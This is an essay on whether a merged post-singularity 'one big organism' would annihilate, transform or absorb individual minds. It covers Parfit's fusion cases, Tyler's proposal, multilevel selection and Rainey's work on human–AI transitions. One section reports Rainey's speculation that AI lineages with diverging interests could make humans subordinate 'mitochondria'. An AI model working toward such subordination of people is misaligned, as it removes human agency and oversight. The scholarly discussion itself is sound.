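# One Big Organism: Would a Merged Post-Singularity World End or Transform Individual Minds?

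## What would count as surviving a merger of minds

Some writers on the far future expect all minds, or even all living things, to fuse into a single whole, which the writer Tim Tyler called "one big organism". Whether the people who joined it would die, change, or carry on as parts of something larger depends on what survival is. Most of the careful work on that question comes from philosophers who considered much smaller mergers, usually of two people.

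This expectation usually comes with another, the singularity, a supposed point at which minds greater than human ones appear and the future stops being predictable by human standards. After it, the minds that merge might be emulations, which are working copies of particular human brains that run on computers. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways to make one. Technicians could freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. Or tiny devices could each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until nothing biological remained. Either way, joining two minds would mean combining data instead of physically joining two brains, though it would still be hard.

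### Persons, subjects and two kinds of unity

In *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) took a person to be a self-conscious being, aware of its identity and its continued existence over time. A subject of experience is whatever has a given set of feelings, perceptions and thoughts, and it need not be a person. For example, a cat is a subject of experience but not a person in Parfit's sense.

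In ordinary life each person seems to have exactly one subject of experience. Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* describes a possible exception. A student in a physics exam sees two ways to tackle the last question and uses a device to block communication between the two halves of the brain. For ten minutes each half does one of the calculations, with one hand, unaware of what the other half is thinking. When the halves are reconnected, the student seems to remember having worked on both. Surgeons have produced something like this division in some epilepsy patients. Parfit found it hard to believe that three people sat the exam, two of whom lived for ten minutes. In his view, there was one person with two streams of experience. Anyone who thinks that every stream must have an owner then has to accept owners that are not persons. Parfit doubted that such owners exist, and preferred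 to say only that the experiences in each stream fall under a single state of awareness.

A merger would plausibly feel like the end of the exam, with no jolt and more memories than before.

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* uses two scales to describe how far a group of people has merged. Rational unity is the degree to which the members share beliefs, aims and decisions and so act as one agent. Two parents who text each other about who can collect a sick child have a little of it. Phenomenal unity (the paper has "phenomenological") is the degree to which the members share experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. The everyday example is people who post photos and videos of what they have just seen. This example overstates what is shared, since two people who watch the same clip have similar experiences in separate streams, and complete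 phenomenal unity would need a single stream. Both scales depend on how much the members share and for how long.

A group can be high on one scale and low on the other. A well-run company may pursue a single plan without any shared experience, as the student in the exam does for ten minutes.

### Why Parfit separated survival from identity

Parfit began with the ordinary case. Someone who goes to bed tonight has many direct links to the person who wakes up there tomorrow, through memories of experiences, intentions that lead to the intended acts, and lasting beliefs, desires and traits. Two people are psychologically connected when such links hold between them, and this connectedness comes in degrees, from several thousand links down to one.

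Parfit thought that no precise number of psychological links could plausibly count as enough, but he offered a rough threshold. He called enough connectedness "strong connectedness" and said it holds if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. In an endnote, he admitted that there are many ways to count links and suggested giving more weight to distinctive ones, because all English speakers remember how to speak English and that does not make them the same person.

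Strong connectedness cannot be the same thing as identity. Identity is transitive: if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z. Strong connectedness is not. A man of fifty may be strongly connected to himself yesterday, and yesterday's man to the man of the day before, and so on back, yet he has few links to himself at thirty. So Parfit defined a second relation, psychological continuity, which holds wherever there is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. (The test is a daily one, so slow change over many years can pass it every night and still leave little of the original.)

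Under what Parfit called the Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is also continuous with the earlier person. The last condition seems to have been added to fix a problem. Parfit's case of division explains why it is there and why he thought it mattered so little.

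Parfit imagined a man, one of identical triplets, in an accident that ruins his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide the man's brain and put half into each brother's body. Parfit assumed that each half has the full range of abilities. Both patients wake up with the man's character and apparent memories, and both believe they are him. What has happened to the man?

- He has not survived. But people do survive with half a brain, so he would have survived if one transplant had worked and surgeons had thrown the other half away. A second success can hardly be what kills him.
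- He has survived as one of the two. But the halves are exactly alike, and nothing could make him one patient rather than the other.
- He has survived as both. But the two patients can live at opposite ends of the earth and play tennis against each other without recognising the opponent. They are two people, and he was one.

Parfit (1971) proposes in *Personal Identity* that we stop asking which of the two patients is the original person. The original person's relation to each patient contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. The relation is not identity only because it holds twice, and to treat that as death is "to confuse nought with two". Identity is one-to-one and all or nothing, but the relations people care about in survival need not be one-to-one, and most come in degrees.

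This argument is strong if one accepts its first step, that a person goes where their brain and psychology go. Parfit knew that some readers would not accept it, and said he would need a different case for them.

### Fusion

After division, Parfit considered fusion, the case that bears on a merger into one big organism. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up with what Parfit called quasi-memories, or q-memories, of both lives. A q-memory is an apparent memory that depends on a real past experience in the way that memories do, except that the experience may have been someone else's. A person with many q-memories would learn to think "someone, probably I, did that". No memories from either life need be lost.

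Some other things must be lost, because two people always differ in their traits, wishes and plans. Parfit suggested that the merged person would keep those that are compatible. If one partner likes Palladio and means to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and means to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and both plans. Incompatible ones would cancel out if they were equally strong, and otherwise the stronger would become weaker. A Labour voter who hates red hair and a Conservative who loves it would become a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

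Parfit granted that calling fusion death is less absurd than calling division death, since the person who wakes up is not wholly like either of the people who lay down. But he used two analogies to argue against calling it death. Many people welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and only "the very self-satisfied" would call that dying. Someone about to fuse can also choose a partner as carefully as someone about to marry, perhaps after a "trial fusion". They have about as much control beforehand over what the new person will do as a fiancé has over what the couple will do. Parfit concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly failure to survive, so what matters in survival can have degrees.

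*Reasons and Persons* is more definite about fusion. Parfit stated there that the new person is best described as neither of the original two. He also rejected the simple formula that keeping half the usual connections is half as good as ordinary survival. The value of the outcome to someone depends on how closely connected they are to the resulting person and on whether that person has features they regard as good. If hypnosis removes a man's laziness, his fear of flying and his memories of a wretched life, he has lost many connections but may be glad of it. If only socialism and Wagner give someone's life meaning, fusing with a Conservative who hates Wagner may be nearly as bad as death.

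Parfit simply stipulated that opposite desires cancel, but a mind that inherited both a love and a loathing of Wagner might just as easily be in conflict with itself. The comparison with marriage is also weak. A bad marriage is bearable because each spouse is still there to complain and can leave, but after a fusion nobody is left in that position.

In the 1971 paper, Parfit also imagined a case close to a merged world, in which beings fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each life lasts only half a year, so "I" covers too little time to be of much use. Psychological continuity doesn't distinguish these beings well either, because there may be two dates such that everyone alive before the first is a psychological ancestor of everyone alive after the second. It would then be true, but nearly worthless to know, that one's psychological line continues. People would be distinguished by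 connectedness, which is how much of one particular person is present in another.

### The living body and the soul

Many philosophers reject the starting point. Eric Olson ties a person's survival to the continuation of a single biological life, and Olson (2015) argues against Parfit's later claim that each of us is only the thinking part of a human being. Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie also defend the single body, on practical and biological grounds. A less demanding version of the bodily view requires only that enough of the same brain stay alive.

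If a person survives only as long as their living body does, memory is irrelevant to survival. If two bodies grow into one new organism, both people have died. If one organism has instead taken in tissue from the other, as a patient takes in a kidney, only the person whose body took in the tissue has survived. Two people with a cable between their brains would both still be alive, even if they shared every thought, because there would still be two bodies. If two people merged as emulations after scans that destroyed their brains, they would have died before the merger began. Chalmers expects holders of biological theories to take this pessimistic view of uploading, while he leans toward the optimistic view but admits that he is unsure.

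The other opposition comes from those who hold that identity is a further fact, beyond the facts about bodies and psychology. In the best-known version, each person is a soul, and "will it be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, even in a fusion. The one body might end up with both souls, one of them, or neither, and the new person's memories would not show which.

Parfit pressed this point with a series of imaginary operations. In the first, surgeons replace a few of a man's cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty. In each later one they replace more, and in the last the patient is a replica of Garbo. In the middle cases the patient is connected about equally to the man and to Garbo, and Parfit later described these as artificial fusions. Someone who thinks that identity is always all or nothing must believe that somewhere in the series a few more cells make the difference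 between the man's living and dying. If a person's whole psychology vanished at some critical point, that would be evidence for this belief. But Parfit argued that the evidence shows psychological connection depends on the brain and can hold to any reduced degree. That makes the soul view harder to accept, but it does not refute someone who says that the line exists and nobody can find it.

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these positions. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% towards a biological view and 12% towards a further-fact view.

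### A and B fuse overnight

Suppose that A and B fuse overnight and that C wakes up. To have round numbers, suppose also that an ordinary night leaves each of them with 1,000 direct links to the person who went to bed, so that Parfit's threshold stands at 500. C keeps 60% of each one's connections: 600 links to A and 600 to B. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because they are shares of what A and B each had. C can remember two childhoods.)

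A and B both pass the threshold. If that were enough for identity, A would be C and B would be C, so A would be B. But A and B were two people before the merger, so at least one of the identities must fail. With equal shares, nothing could decide which, so the reasonable answer is that C is neither of them. The 1971 version of the criterion gives this result directly, since it rules out identity between A and C if anyone who lived at the same time as A, as B did, is also continuous with C. The 1984 wording was written for division and mentions only a second person continuous with the *earlier* one, so the reasoning for fusion has to be added separately.

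Suppose B had never been involved and an illness had cost A 400 links in the same night. A would have passed the threshold with no rival, and would have woken up alive but badly changed. So A fails to be C only because B also has a share in C, and this looks no more like a death than the second successful transplant did. The parallel is limited, because after division each patient has everything the man had, whereas after fusion 400 of A's links are gone and C has B's wishes to deal with as well. The argument shows that fusion can be about as good for A as surviving a serious illness and waking with many of someone else's memories, but not that it is as good as an ordinary night's sleep.

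David Lewis's account in *Survival and Identity* preserves identity through fusion by treating persons as made up of stages. A and B are two persons who begin to overlap when they fuse, and C is a stretch of life that belongs to both rather than a third person. Parfit objected that, in a case of division, one of the later people stands in the relation that matters to a life he is no part of. This objection seems to have less force for someone anticipating fusion, because on Lewis's account everything C does is part of A's life. But it is also part of B's life, so A and B could never disagree about anything after the fusion, and A might wonder what this kind of survival was worth.

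If the shares are instead 70% and 30%, C has 700 links to A and 300 to B. Only A has enough links to pass, so by the criterion A is C and B no longer exists, though C remembers a good deal of B's life.

Under this test, one trivial link can decide whether A is C. If A has 700 links and B has 499, A is C. If B gains one more, perhaps the memory of a bus timetable, B passes too and A is no longer C, even though nothing in A's relation to C has changed. A would be foolish to welcome the first outcome and dread the second, which is the best reason to think A should care about the connections and not the verdict. The same goes for B, who might sensibly prefer 300 links to 600 of another sort if the 300 include B's love for B's children and the work B most wanted to finish.

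### Three outcomes and four questions

A person who enters a merger may undergo annihilation, transformation or absorption. In *annihilation*, neither the person nor anything that mattered in the person's survival continues. In *transformation*, someone continues from the earlier person but is greatly changed. This does not require identity, so A and B are both transformed in the 60/60 case. In *absorption*, parts of a person such as memories, skills or feelings continue inside a larger mind but no longer make up a person. This roughly describes B in the 70/30 case. The borders between these outcomes are vague for the same reason that the threshold is. A merger that kept nothing of B except the ability to speak English would be annihilation, even though one of B's skills had continued.

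People disagree most about absorption, the complete loss of individuality in a group mind. Danaher and Petersen compare it with suicide, except that some components of the person, including some aspects of the person's sentience, carry on inside the whole. They count this in favour of joining. It matters to someone who cares what becomes of those components, but perhaps not to someone who wanted to go on existing.

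Four questions sort out which of these outcomes a proposed merger would bring.

1. Is there still a subject of experience for each former person? This comes down to counting streams. Two people with one plan and two streams have not lost anything here. The answer may also be no for everyone, since if consciousness has to be biological, as some philosophers hold and Chalmers doubts, a merged mind made of emulations would have no experience at all.

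2. Does enough memory and character carry over? Parfit's half is a rough guide for two people. For millions it is hard to see how his rule of cancelling desires could leave much that was distinctive of anyone, unless the whole kept its members' characters in separate compartments.

3. Can each still decide, and refuse? Danaher and Petersen distinguish a broad kind of hivemind, in which individual agents together form a further agent, from a narrow kind, in which they have dissolved into it. In the broad kind a member can still say no. In the narrow kind there is no member left to ask, so consent has to come beforehand.

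4. Can anyone undo the joining? Danaher and Petersen want members to be free to withdraw wherever enough individuality remains, and suggest trying moderate degrees of union before any irreversible step. Dividing the merged mind again is not enough. If C splits in the spring, the result is two people who are both like C. To get A and B back, someone would have to know which memories and wishes had belonged to whom.

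## Tim Tyler's proposal that all life fuse into one organism

In his web essay *One Big Orgainsm* (the spelling is his), Tim Tyler proposed merging all living things into one organism to end natural selection. Parfit's couples, by contrast, fuse for personal reasons, much as people marry. Tyler wrote very little in the essay about what would happen to the people who became part of the organism. He described a single organism spanning the planet as "at least vaguely possible", but never argued that it would be the best future.

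### From Dawkins's complaint to a single winner

Tyler began with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who has called natural selection a "ruthlessly cruel process" and complained of its waste. Dawkins also believed that humans can resist it because their brains can plan ahead. People already act against the interests of their genes in a small way by using contraception, and Dawkins saw no reason they should not rebel on a large scale.

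Tyler asked what a large rebellion could consist of. People who opt out do themselves little good and leave a world without their kind in it. His alternative was to remove competition between agents that differ, which selection depends on. If the dominant organisms all fused, there would be no rivals among them to select between. If all life fused, natural selection might stop completely. Tyler qualified both claims with "perhaps".

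Tyler described two routes to a single organism, the first of which is merger. He thought organisms had become more deeply nested over the history of life, and he expected firms to continue this trend by becoming composite organisms with their own inheritance mechanisms. Governments might then become organisms with firms as their organs. He took the growth of civilisations as a sign that a world government would eventually form, and he thought it the most likely candidate for the single organism. It would develop one or more large brains, perhaps in industrial centres, and an immune system, perhaps from today's hospitals. Competition authorities now stop firms from merging too far, but Tyler doubted that these authorities would last because he thought competition was wasteful.

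The other way is conquest. One very successful organism copies itself many times and wipes out its major competitors. It then keeps itself from fragmenting by sequencing the genes of new parts and eliminating any mutants at birth.

The difference between merger and conquest matters greatly to the people concerned, though Tyler moved from one to the other with only an "alternatively". In a merger, existing people become part of the whole, and what becomes of them depends on the questions about memory and experience that Parfit's cases raise. In a conquest, most of them are annihilated as the winner's rivals, and the only minds in the final organism are copies of one original.

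Parasites make either route harder. An ordinary organism has no reason to keep fighting its parasites once they are only a minor nuisance, but one that cared enough about its future security might try to eliminate them all. Tyler admitted that humans are nowhere near doing this, and that experience with complex engineered systems suggests any complex organism will be prone to infection. He said only that eliminating all parasites did not seem logically impossible. Symbionts, which live with a host and often help it, would also have to be eliminated or very tightly controlled, because they might evolve faster than the host.

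Tyler did not totally rule out a single organism spanning different planets and stars. He pointed out that the ants of one nest function as a single creature although they are physically apart. He suggested that in the far future one organism might fill the universe, and that it could call itself "The Winner".

Without rivals, the merged organism would have no particular reason to improve. Tyler expected self-directed "mutations" to determine how it changed. In a separate talk, *Self-Directed Evolution*, he defines an intelligent mutation as one in which intelligence affects how variations arise, so the organism would presumably design its own changes. It could do as it liked without fear that another organism would "eat its lunch", at least while it was fairly confident of being alone. Tyler thought this freedom from competition might last until the organism broke up into parts that began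 to compete again.

In *There Is Grandeur in This View of Life*, Dawkins also argues that without the cruel arms races between predators and prey, and between parasites and hosts, there would be no nervous systems capable of seeing anything. The winning organism would inherit the products of those arms races, but nothing outside it would penalise it for letting them decay.

### Selection between groups and within them

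The Price equation, named after George Price, gives a way to check Tyler's central claim. It splits evolutionary change into a part that comes from competition between groups and a part that arises inside them. Steven Frank's *The Price Equation Program* (2018) gives this version:

$$\Delta\bar p=\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta p)$$

A cheat is any part of a group that multiplies at the expense of the rest. In a population of groups that contain cooperators and cheats, the symbols mean the following.

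- $p$ is the share of cheats in a particular group, and $\bar p$ is their share in the whole population.
- $\Delta$ means the change from one generation to the next, so $\Delta\bar p$ is what we want to know.
- $w$ is the fitness of a group relative to the average group. A group with $w=1.2$ grows 20% more than average.
- $\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)$ is the covariance of fitness and cheating. It is negative if groups with more cheats grow more slowly. This term is selection between groups.
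- $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta p)$ is the average change inside the groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more. This term is selection within groups. (Strictly, it takes in any change inside a group, including new mutations.)

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 20% cheats and the other with 80%. Cheats lower a group's fitness, so the first group has $w=1.2$ and the second has $w=0.8$. Within each group, though, a cheat leaves 10% more offspring than a cooperator.

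The covariance is the average of $w\times p$ minus the average of $w$ times the average of $p$, which is $0.44-0.50=-0.06$. The share of cheats rises by about 1.5 percentage points inside the groups, so the second term is about $+0.015$. The sum is about $-0.045$, so cheats fall from 50% of the population to 45.5%, even though their share rose in both groups.

If the two groups fuse and nothing else changes, the first term becomes zero, because a covariance between groups requires more than one group. This removes the only thing that was limiting the cheats. The second term remains, so with the same 10% advantage they go from 50% to about 52.4%.

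So fusion would end selection between organisms, as Tyler said, but would not by itself end natural selection. Tyler noted that selection also occurs among the cells inside a body, which is called somatic selection, and he concluded that nobody could eliminate it completely. He thought the organism could keep it low by avoiding accidents and taking care not to introduce errors or variation. The equation shows that this care would be the only check left after the merger.

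Another difficulty is why anyone would expect the fused whole to work as an organism. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, shows that groups come to look designed for their own success only if something more or less totally abolishes selection inside them, such as clonality, where all the members are genetically identical, or repression of competition. Without these, selection can favour traits that make the group worse off. In a computer model in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruism tended to lose ground inside colonies and could persist only if selection among colonies made up for the loss, but one big organism would have no other colonies to compete with.

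### One cheat in a million

How fast would trouble come? Suppose that a cheating lineage makes up one in a million of the organism's parts and leaves 10% more copies each generation than everything else. The ratio of cheats to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation, and the cheats reach half of the whole when

$$n=\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1.1}\approx\frac{13.82}{0.0953}\approx 145 \text{ generations.}$$

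After 100 generations, the cheats are still only 1.4% of the population. They reach half by generation 145 and 99% by about generation 193.

At 25 years a generation, 145 human generations take about 3,600 years. Bacteria that divide every half hour go through as many in three days. If the parts are minds that run on computers, a generation is the time a mind needs to copy itself and start the copy, so at one copy a day the takeover would take less than five months.

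Enough policing prevents the takeover. If the rest of the organism destroys a fraction $d$ of the cheats' offspring, the growth factor becomes $1.1\times(1-d)$, which drops below 1 once $d$ is more than one eleventh, or about 9%. Destroying 10% therefore makes the lineage shrink, while destroying 8% only delays the takeover to about 1,160 generations.

This makes Tyler's proposal look more workable than the equation alone does. His check at birth would not have to be perfect, because the offspring of any mutant that passed by luck would face the same check. The danger to the organism would be a mutant whose offspring *inherit* the ability to pass, or one that corrupts the checkers. For such a lineage, $d$ is close to zero, and the figure of 145 generations applies again.

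Parasites are good at this kind of evasion, and Tyler remarked on how rapidly they adapt to their hosts' weaknesses. His precautions against mutants would make the organism more vulnerable to parasites. Identical parts give selection no variation to act on, but they also share every weakness, so a disease could spread through all of them as it can through a field planted with a single crop variety.

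Distance is a problem for the same reason. A report from the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, so policing would have to be local. If the local police in different star systems diverged, there would again be several groups, and the between-group term would return. Ants can act as one creature because their nest is small enough for them to interact within minutes.

### How existing organisms restrain their parts

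Larger organisms have formed out of smaller ones several times, and biologists call these events evolutionary transitions in individuality. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe combined into the complex cell, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with queens and workers. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey writes that in each of these events, units that used to reproduce on their own lost much of their autonomy and came to share a reproductive fate.

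An animal's body usually starts from a single fertilised egg, so its cells are clones and at first have no genetic reason to compete. The review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) concludes that conflict was therefore absent when multicellular life began and became important later. In insect colonies, whose members are not clones, it probably mattered from the start. Tyler's conquering organism is like the body because it is made of copies, but his merger of states and firms would begin with far more conflict than any beehive.

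Clonality declines as cells divide and mutate, and large animals have further safeguards. Many set aside a separate germ line early in life, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutant liver cell can multiply inside the liver, but its descendants cannot pass into the next generation. Damaged and surplus cells also kill themselves through programmed cell death. Tyler found this reassuring. He wrote that cells "don't mind dying" in the service of their owner, and that since there is no real suffering, selection inside the organism would lack what people find objectionable in nature.

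Cancer occurs when these safeguards fail. A line of cells goes on dividing when it should stop, and selection inside the body then favours the descendants that divide and survive best. The cancer usually dies with the animal, but Rainey describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where tumour cells pass from one animal to another and have become lineages that evolve independently.

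A species can survive when cancer kills one of its members because the others live on. Having many members also allowed natural selection to improve their defences, since animals that resisted cancer poorly tended to leave fewer descendants. One big organism would have no other body if cancer killed it, and no competitors whose better defences could replace its own, so it would have to maintain itself by foresight.

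In honeybee colonies, the parts that police each other are whole animals. Workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and because unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, a worker can have sons. She shares more genes with her own sons (a relatedness of 0.5) than with the queen's sons, who are her brothers (0.25). Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. If there was only one, it is 0.375, which is higher than for brothers. But honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so most workers are only half-sisters, and with ten fathers it is about 0.15. A worker's genes then do best if she lays eggs herself and stops other workers from doing so.

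In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers stop each other from reproducing, using a design described in Ratnieks's lecture *Male Production*. They placed worker-laid eggs from colonies without a queen and queen-laid eggs from colonies with one in neighbouring cells of a comb. They then put the comb into another hive, behind a grid that kept the queen out, and checked at intervals which eggs were left. After an hour, the queen-laid eggs were still there, but many worker-laid eggs had gone. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs.

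In this artificial set-up, the researchers chose the eggs and placed them by hand. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, studied ordinary hives. He used an enzyme that differed between queens and most of their workers to identify whether a queen or a worker had laid each of nearly 2,000 male eggs. Workers laid an estimated 7% of the male eggs, though only about one worker in 10,000 was laying. Other workers removed these eggs at 2.6% a minute, so half were gone in less than half an hour, and only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Visscher concluded that continuing antagonism among the bees maintains their cooperation.

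Policing also seems to make cheating rarer. Ratnieks's lecture reports a comparison of nine wasp species and the honeybee in which fewer workers laid eggs in species where other workers killed a larger share of those eggs. Presumably this restraint evolved through selection over many generations. Châline, Martin and Ratnieks (2004) report in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* that workers normally stop policing when their colony loses its queen and fails to raise another. Many workers then lay eggs, and the colony rears a last batch of males before it dies out. In the exceptional colony the paper describes, workers kept destroying the eggs.

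A hive with this much egg-eating can count as a single organism under David Queller and Joan Strassmann's definition. As *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* explains, they define an organism as a functional system whose elements cooperate to keep it stable and working, however those elements reproduce. The more the elements cooperate and the less they conflict, the more of an organism the system is. *Contextual organismality* compares this definition with stricter tests, including one that requires selection within the group to have ended. It recommends looking at the conditions that keep a group together or dissolve it, because a group's place on any such scale can change.

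Tyler's organism could score very well on Queller and Strassmann's scale, but it fits some other definitions less easily. *This Is My Vision of "Life"* (Dawkins, 2015) defines an organism by the single exit through which its genes reach the future, and a planet-wide body that never reproduced would have no such exit. Rainey requires reproduction and heredity at the level of the whole, which such a body would also lack.

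This affects the trend on which Tyler relied. Each earlier transition produced *many* new individuals, and competition among them helped to perfect the new design. No transition has ended with one individual. As mergers reduced the number of wholes, that competition would weaken, and with the last merger it would stop. The history of life therefore gives some support to bigger and more deeply nested organisms, but very little to the final step. (Conquest needs no such trend, only a winner.)

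Even the earlier steps are doubtful for firms and states. *Human societal development*, a paper on whether society is becoming a new individual, traces the comparison of society with an organism to Herbert Spencer. Since the mid-1990s, some scientists have suggested that humans are going through a transition of this kind. But Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks people are highly unlikely to come to live like ants or bees. He also observes in the 2026 paper that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce, so they lack the inheritance Tyler expected them to acquire.

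### Cells, ants and people

Cells and insects lost different things when they became parts of larger units. Animal cells lost independent reproduction and most of their ability to live alone. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy, also lost most of its genome. Worker ants and bees mostly stopped reproducing, but each kept its own brain and still perceives, learns and decides what to do next. A colony can therefore rank high on Queller and Strassmann's scale without its members sharing a stream of experience, if insects have experience at all.

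Becoming part of an organism, in the biologists' sense, therefore need not end anyone's mind. A stable whole has to control how its members multiply. A world that strictly limited who could have children or copy themselves might leave each member's experience, memory and character unchanged. The first two of the four questions to ask about any merger could then have favourable answers.

The other two concern whether members can refuse and whether anyone can undo the joining, and the biological precedents are bad. A mitochondrion cannot leave its cell, and if a worker bee lays an egg, another worker will probably eat it. Anyone who left Tyler's organism and had descendants elsewhere would found a rival lineage, which the organism exists to prevent. It could therefore hardly allow a right to secede, though it could tolerate plenty of disagreement, and even people who refused to work for it,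 as long as they did not multiply faster than the rest.

We can conclude much less about whether a person could survive being absorbed more deeply than an ant is into its colony. Cells had no memories, plans or character to lose when they joined to form bodies, so the success of bodies is no evidence that people could merge in the same way and keep what matters to them. In *Many Species, One Mind*, Kevin Kelly describes a global mind as a composite of many minds and argues that it would do things that no mind made of unthinking parts could. He does not show this, but he is right that a brain, which is made of cells that do not think, is a poor guide to a global mind.

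Tyler's reassurance about somatic selection fails for the same reason. Selection among an organism's parts seemed harmless to him because cells do not suffer. If the parts are people, removing surplus people or eliminating "mutants at birth" is what Dawkins complained of, done on purpose. Someone who joined Tyler's project out of horror at nature's cruelty would have to insist either that the parts feel nothing or that the merged organism restrains them without killing them.

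Fusing people so completely that no separate persons remain would not avoid selection either. The Price equation applies to more than genes, and Gardner notes that it has uses outside evolutionary biology. Inside one enormous mind, habits and beliefs could still spread at different rates, and one that spread easily might do so even if it harmed the whole. The mind could prevent this by letting nothing vary, but it would then find it hard to learn, because trying things out and keeping what works is also a form of selection.

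### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Biologists have recently given serious attention to a more modest merger. In a 2025 opinion piece in PNAS, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI may come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on the two together. In the opening, which Bownds (2025) reprints on a blog, they ask the reader to imagine an AI system spread across the globe. It does not reproduce, but it advises and mediates everywhere, learns from people and shapes them, and probably modifies its own code in response to feedback.

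Their main comparison is with the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. The summary lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These signs show dependence, but people have also depended on farming for thousands of years without forming a new individual with their crops.

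Hochberg says in the same summary that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms. The wholes did become more complex and stable, but that is little comfort to a part that loses its autonomy. According to the Santa Fe Institute's news brief (2025), the two biologists think it hard to predict whether the transition would be adaptive, and want people to study past transitions to steer towards cooperation that preserves human agency.

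Rainey's 2026 paper, a follow-up, is more exact about what would count, and more worried. It separates three routes.

1. AI systems persist and are updated without reproducing, as today's large language models are. They can change which humans leave descendants, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring, so it remains largely outside full individuality.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, and enter partnerships with humans like those between species. Their interests may diverge from ours, and the partnership would need policing.
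3. Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. The pair of human and AI then has parents and offspring, and selection can act on the pair. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

The global system at the start of the 2025 article belongs to the first route, so it does not meet Rainey's later standard. Tyler's organism does not meet it either, since it too would persist without descendants. The second and third routes would produce many competing composites, which would move natural selection up a level without ending it.

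Rainey also suggests that firms could start to reproduce if AI systems held their routines and knowledge in a form others could copy into new settings. Market competition would then favour firms that generated similar firms, and employees would probably be selected or trained for compliance. Schönfeldt discusses this possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Such copying would supply the inheritance mechanism missing from Tyler's account of firms as organisms, but the result would again be many organisms rather than one.

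In the complex cell, one partner became the nucleus, which governs, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that humans could end up "as the mitochondria", essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Selection on a composite of humans and AI does not depend on where its parts came from. The argument holds only if selection acts on the composite, which nobody has shown.

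In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg that even if a human and an AI became one evolutionary individual, they would not necessarily be one thinker. Shi argues that many biological collectives are units of selection without being cognitive individuals, and that minds can also become more integrated without forming a new unit of selection.

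Shi counts a human and an AI as a single thinker only if both maintain the same representations of events over time, each can revise them, and a revision by one changes how the other later remembers or reasons. Reliable teamwork alone does not meet this standard. Shi ranks human–AI relations on five levels, from using a tool to this kind of shared thinking. Support for memory and planning is common today, stable two-way routines are emerging, and nobody has established a case of the highest level. Experiments would provide evidence of one if, for example, a person's recollection changed the AI's record and the AI's retrieval then measurably reorganised what the person remembered.

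Even that would not settle how many subjects there are. An old couple are still two subjects, even if they partly meet Shi's test by correcting each other's stories and coming to remember the corrected versions.

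## A world where parts of minds are copied, shared and rented

Tyler touched on the fate of the people inside the organism in an online argument in October 2008. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published *Beyond the Reach of God* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote that if God existed, some horrors would be too great for God to allow, and the obvious example was "true death, mind-annihilation". He argued that nothing in the physics of the actual universe protects either one person or humanity from such horrors.

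The commenter Phil Goetz objected that Yudkowsky wanted to save people without having worked out what a person is or saying what it meant to save one in a future that "we don't have the nouns for yet". He also thought Yudkowsky was too attached to the idea that identity belongs to separate bodies. Goetz said that the more coherent versions of Yudkowsky's ideas, which he had heard from Michael Vassar, implied "annihilation or equivalent transformation of all of us" by the day after the singularity. He suspected that Yudkowsky was either concealing this or hadn't thought hard about it.

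Goetz soon corrected himself further down the *Beyond the Reach of God* thread, writing that Vassar "didn't mention annihilation" and that this was Goetz's own extrapolation. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what Vassar believed, and worse evidence of what Yudkowsky planned. The word "equivalent" is also questionable, since someone who is greatly changed may have kept much that a dead person has lost.

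Someone, probably Tyler, replied that death is a problem mainly because of "uncopyable minds", which would become copyable once they were digital. Goetz answered that death as we know it makes sense only because each of us has a clearly defined locus of subjectivity, a single place where experience happens. He imagined a world in which people trade memories, make and trim copies of themselves every day, rent out their thoughts and pay a company in India to compute their emotions. He asked how anybody there would know if "you" had died.

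Tyler replied that this sounded like one big organism, and that the Borg, the fictional collective in *Star Trek*, worked similarly. Death, he wrote, "would become rather like cutting your toenails". Goetz saw some similarity but doubted that central control would work well, and the two then argued about whether competition wastes effort. Surviving copies of the thread omit most commenters' names, but replies addressed to "Phil" and "Tim" show that Goetz wrote the description and Tyler wrote the answer.

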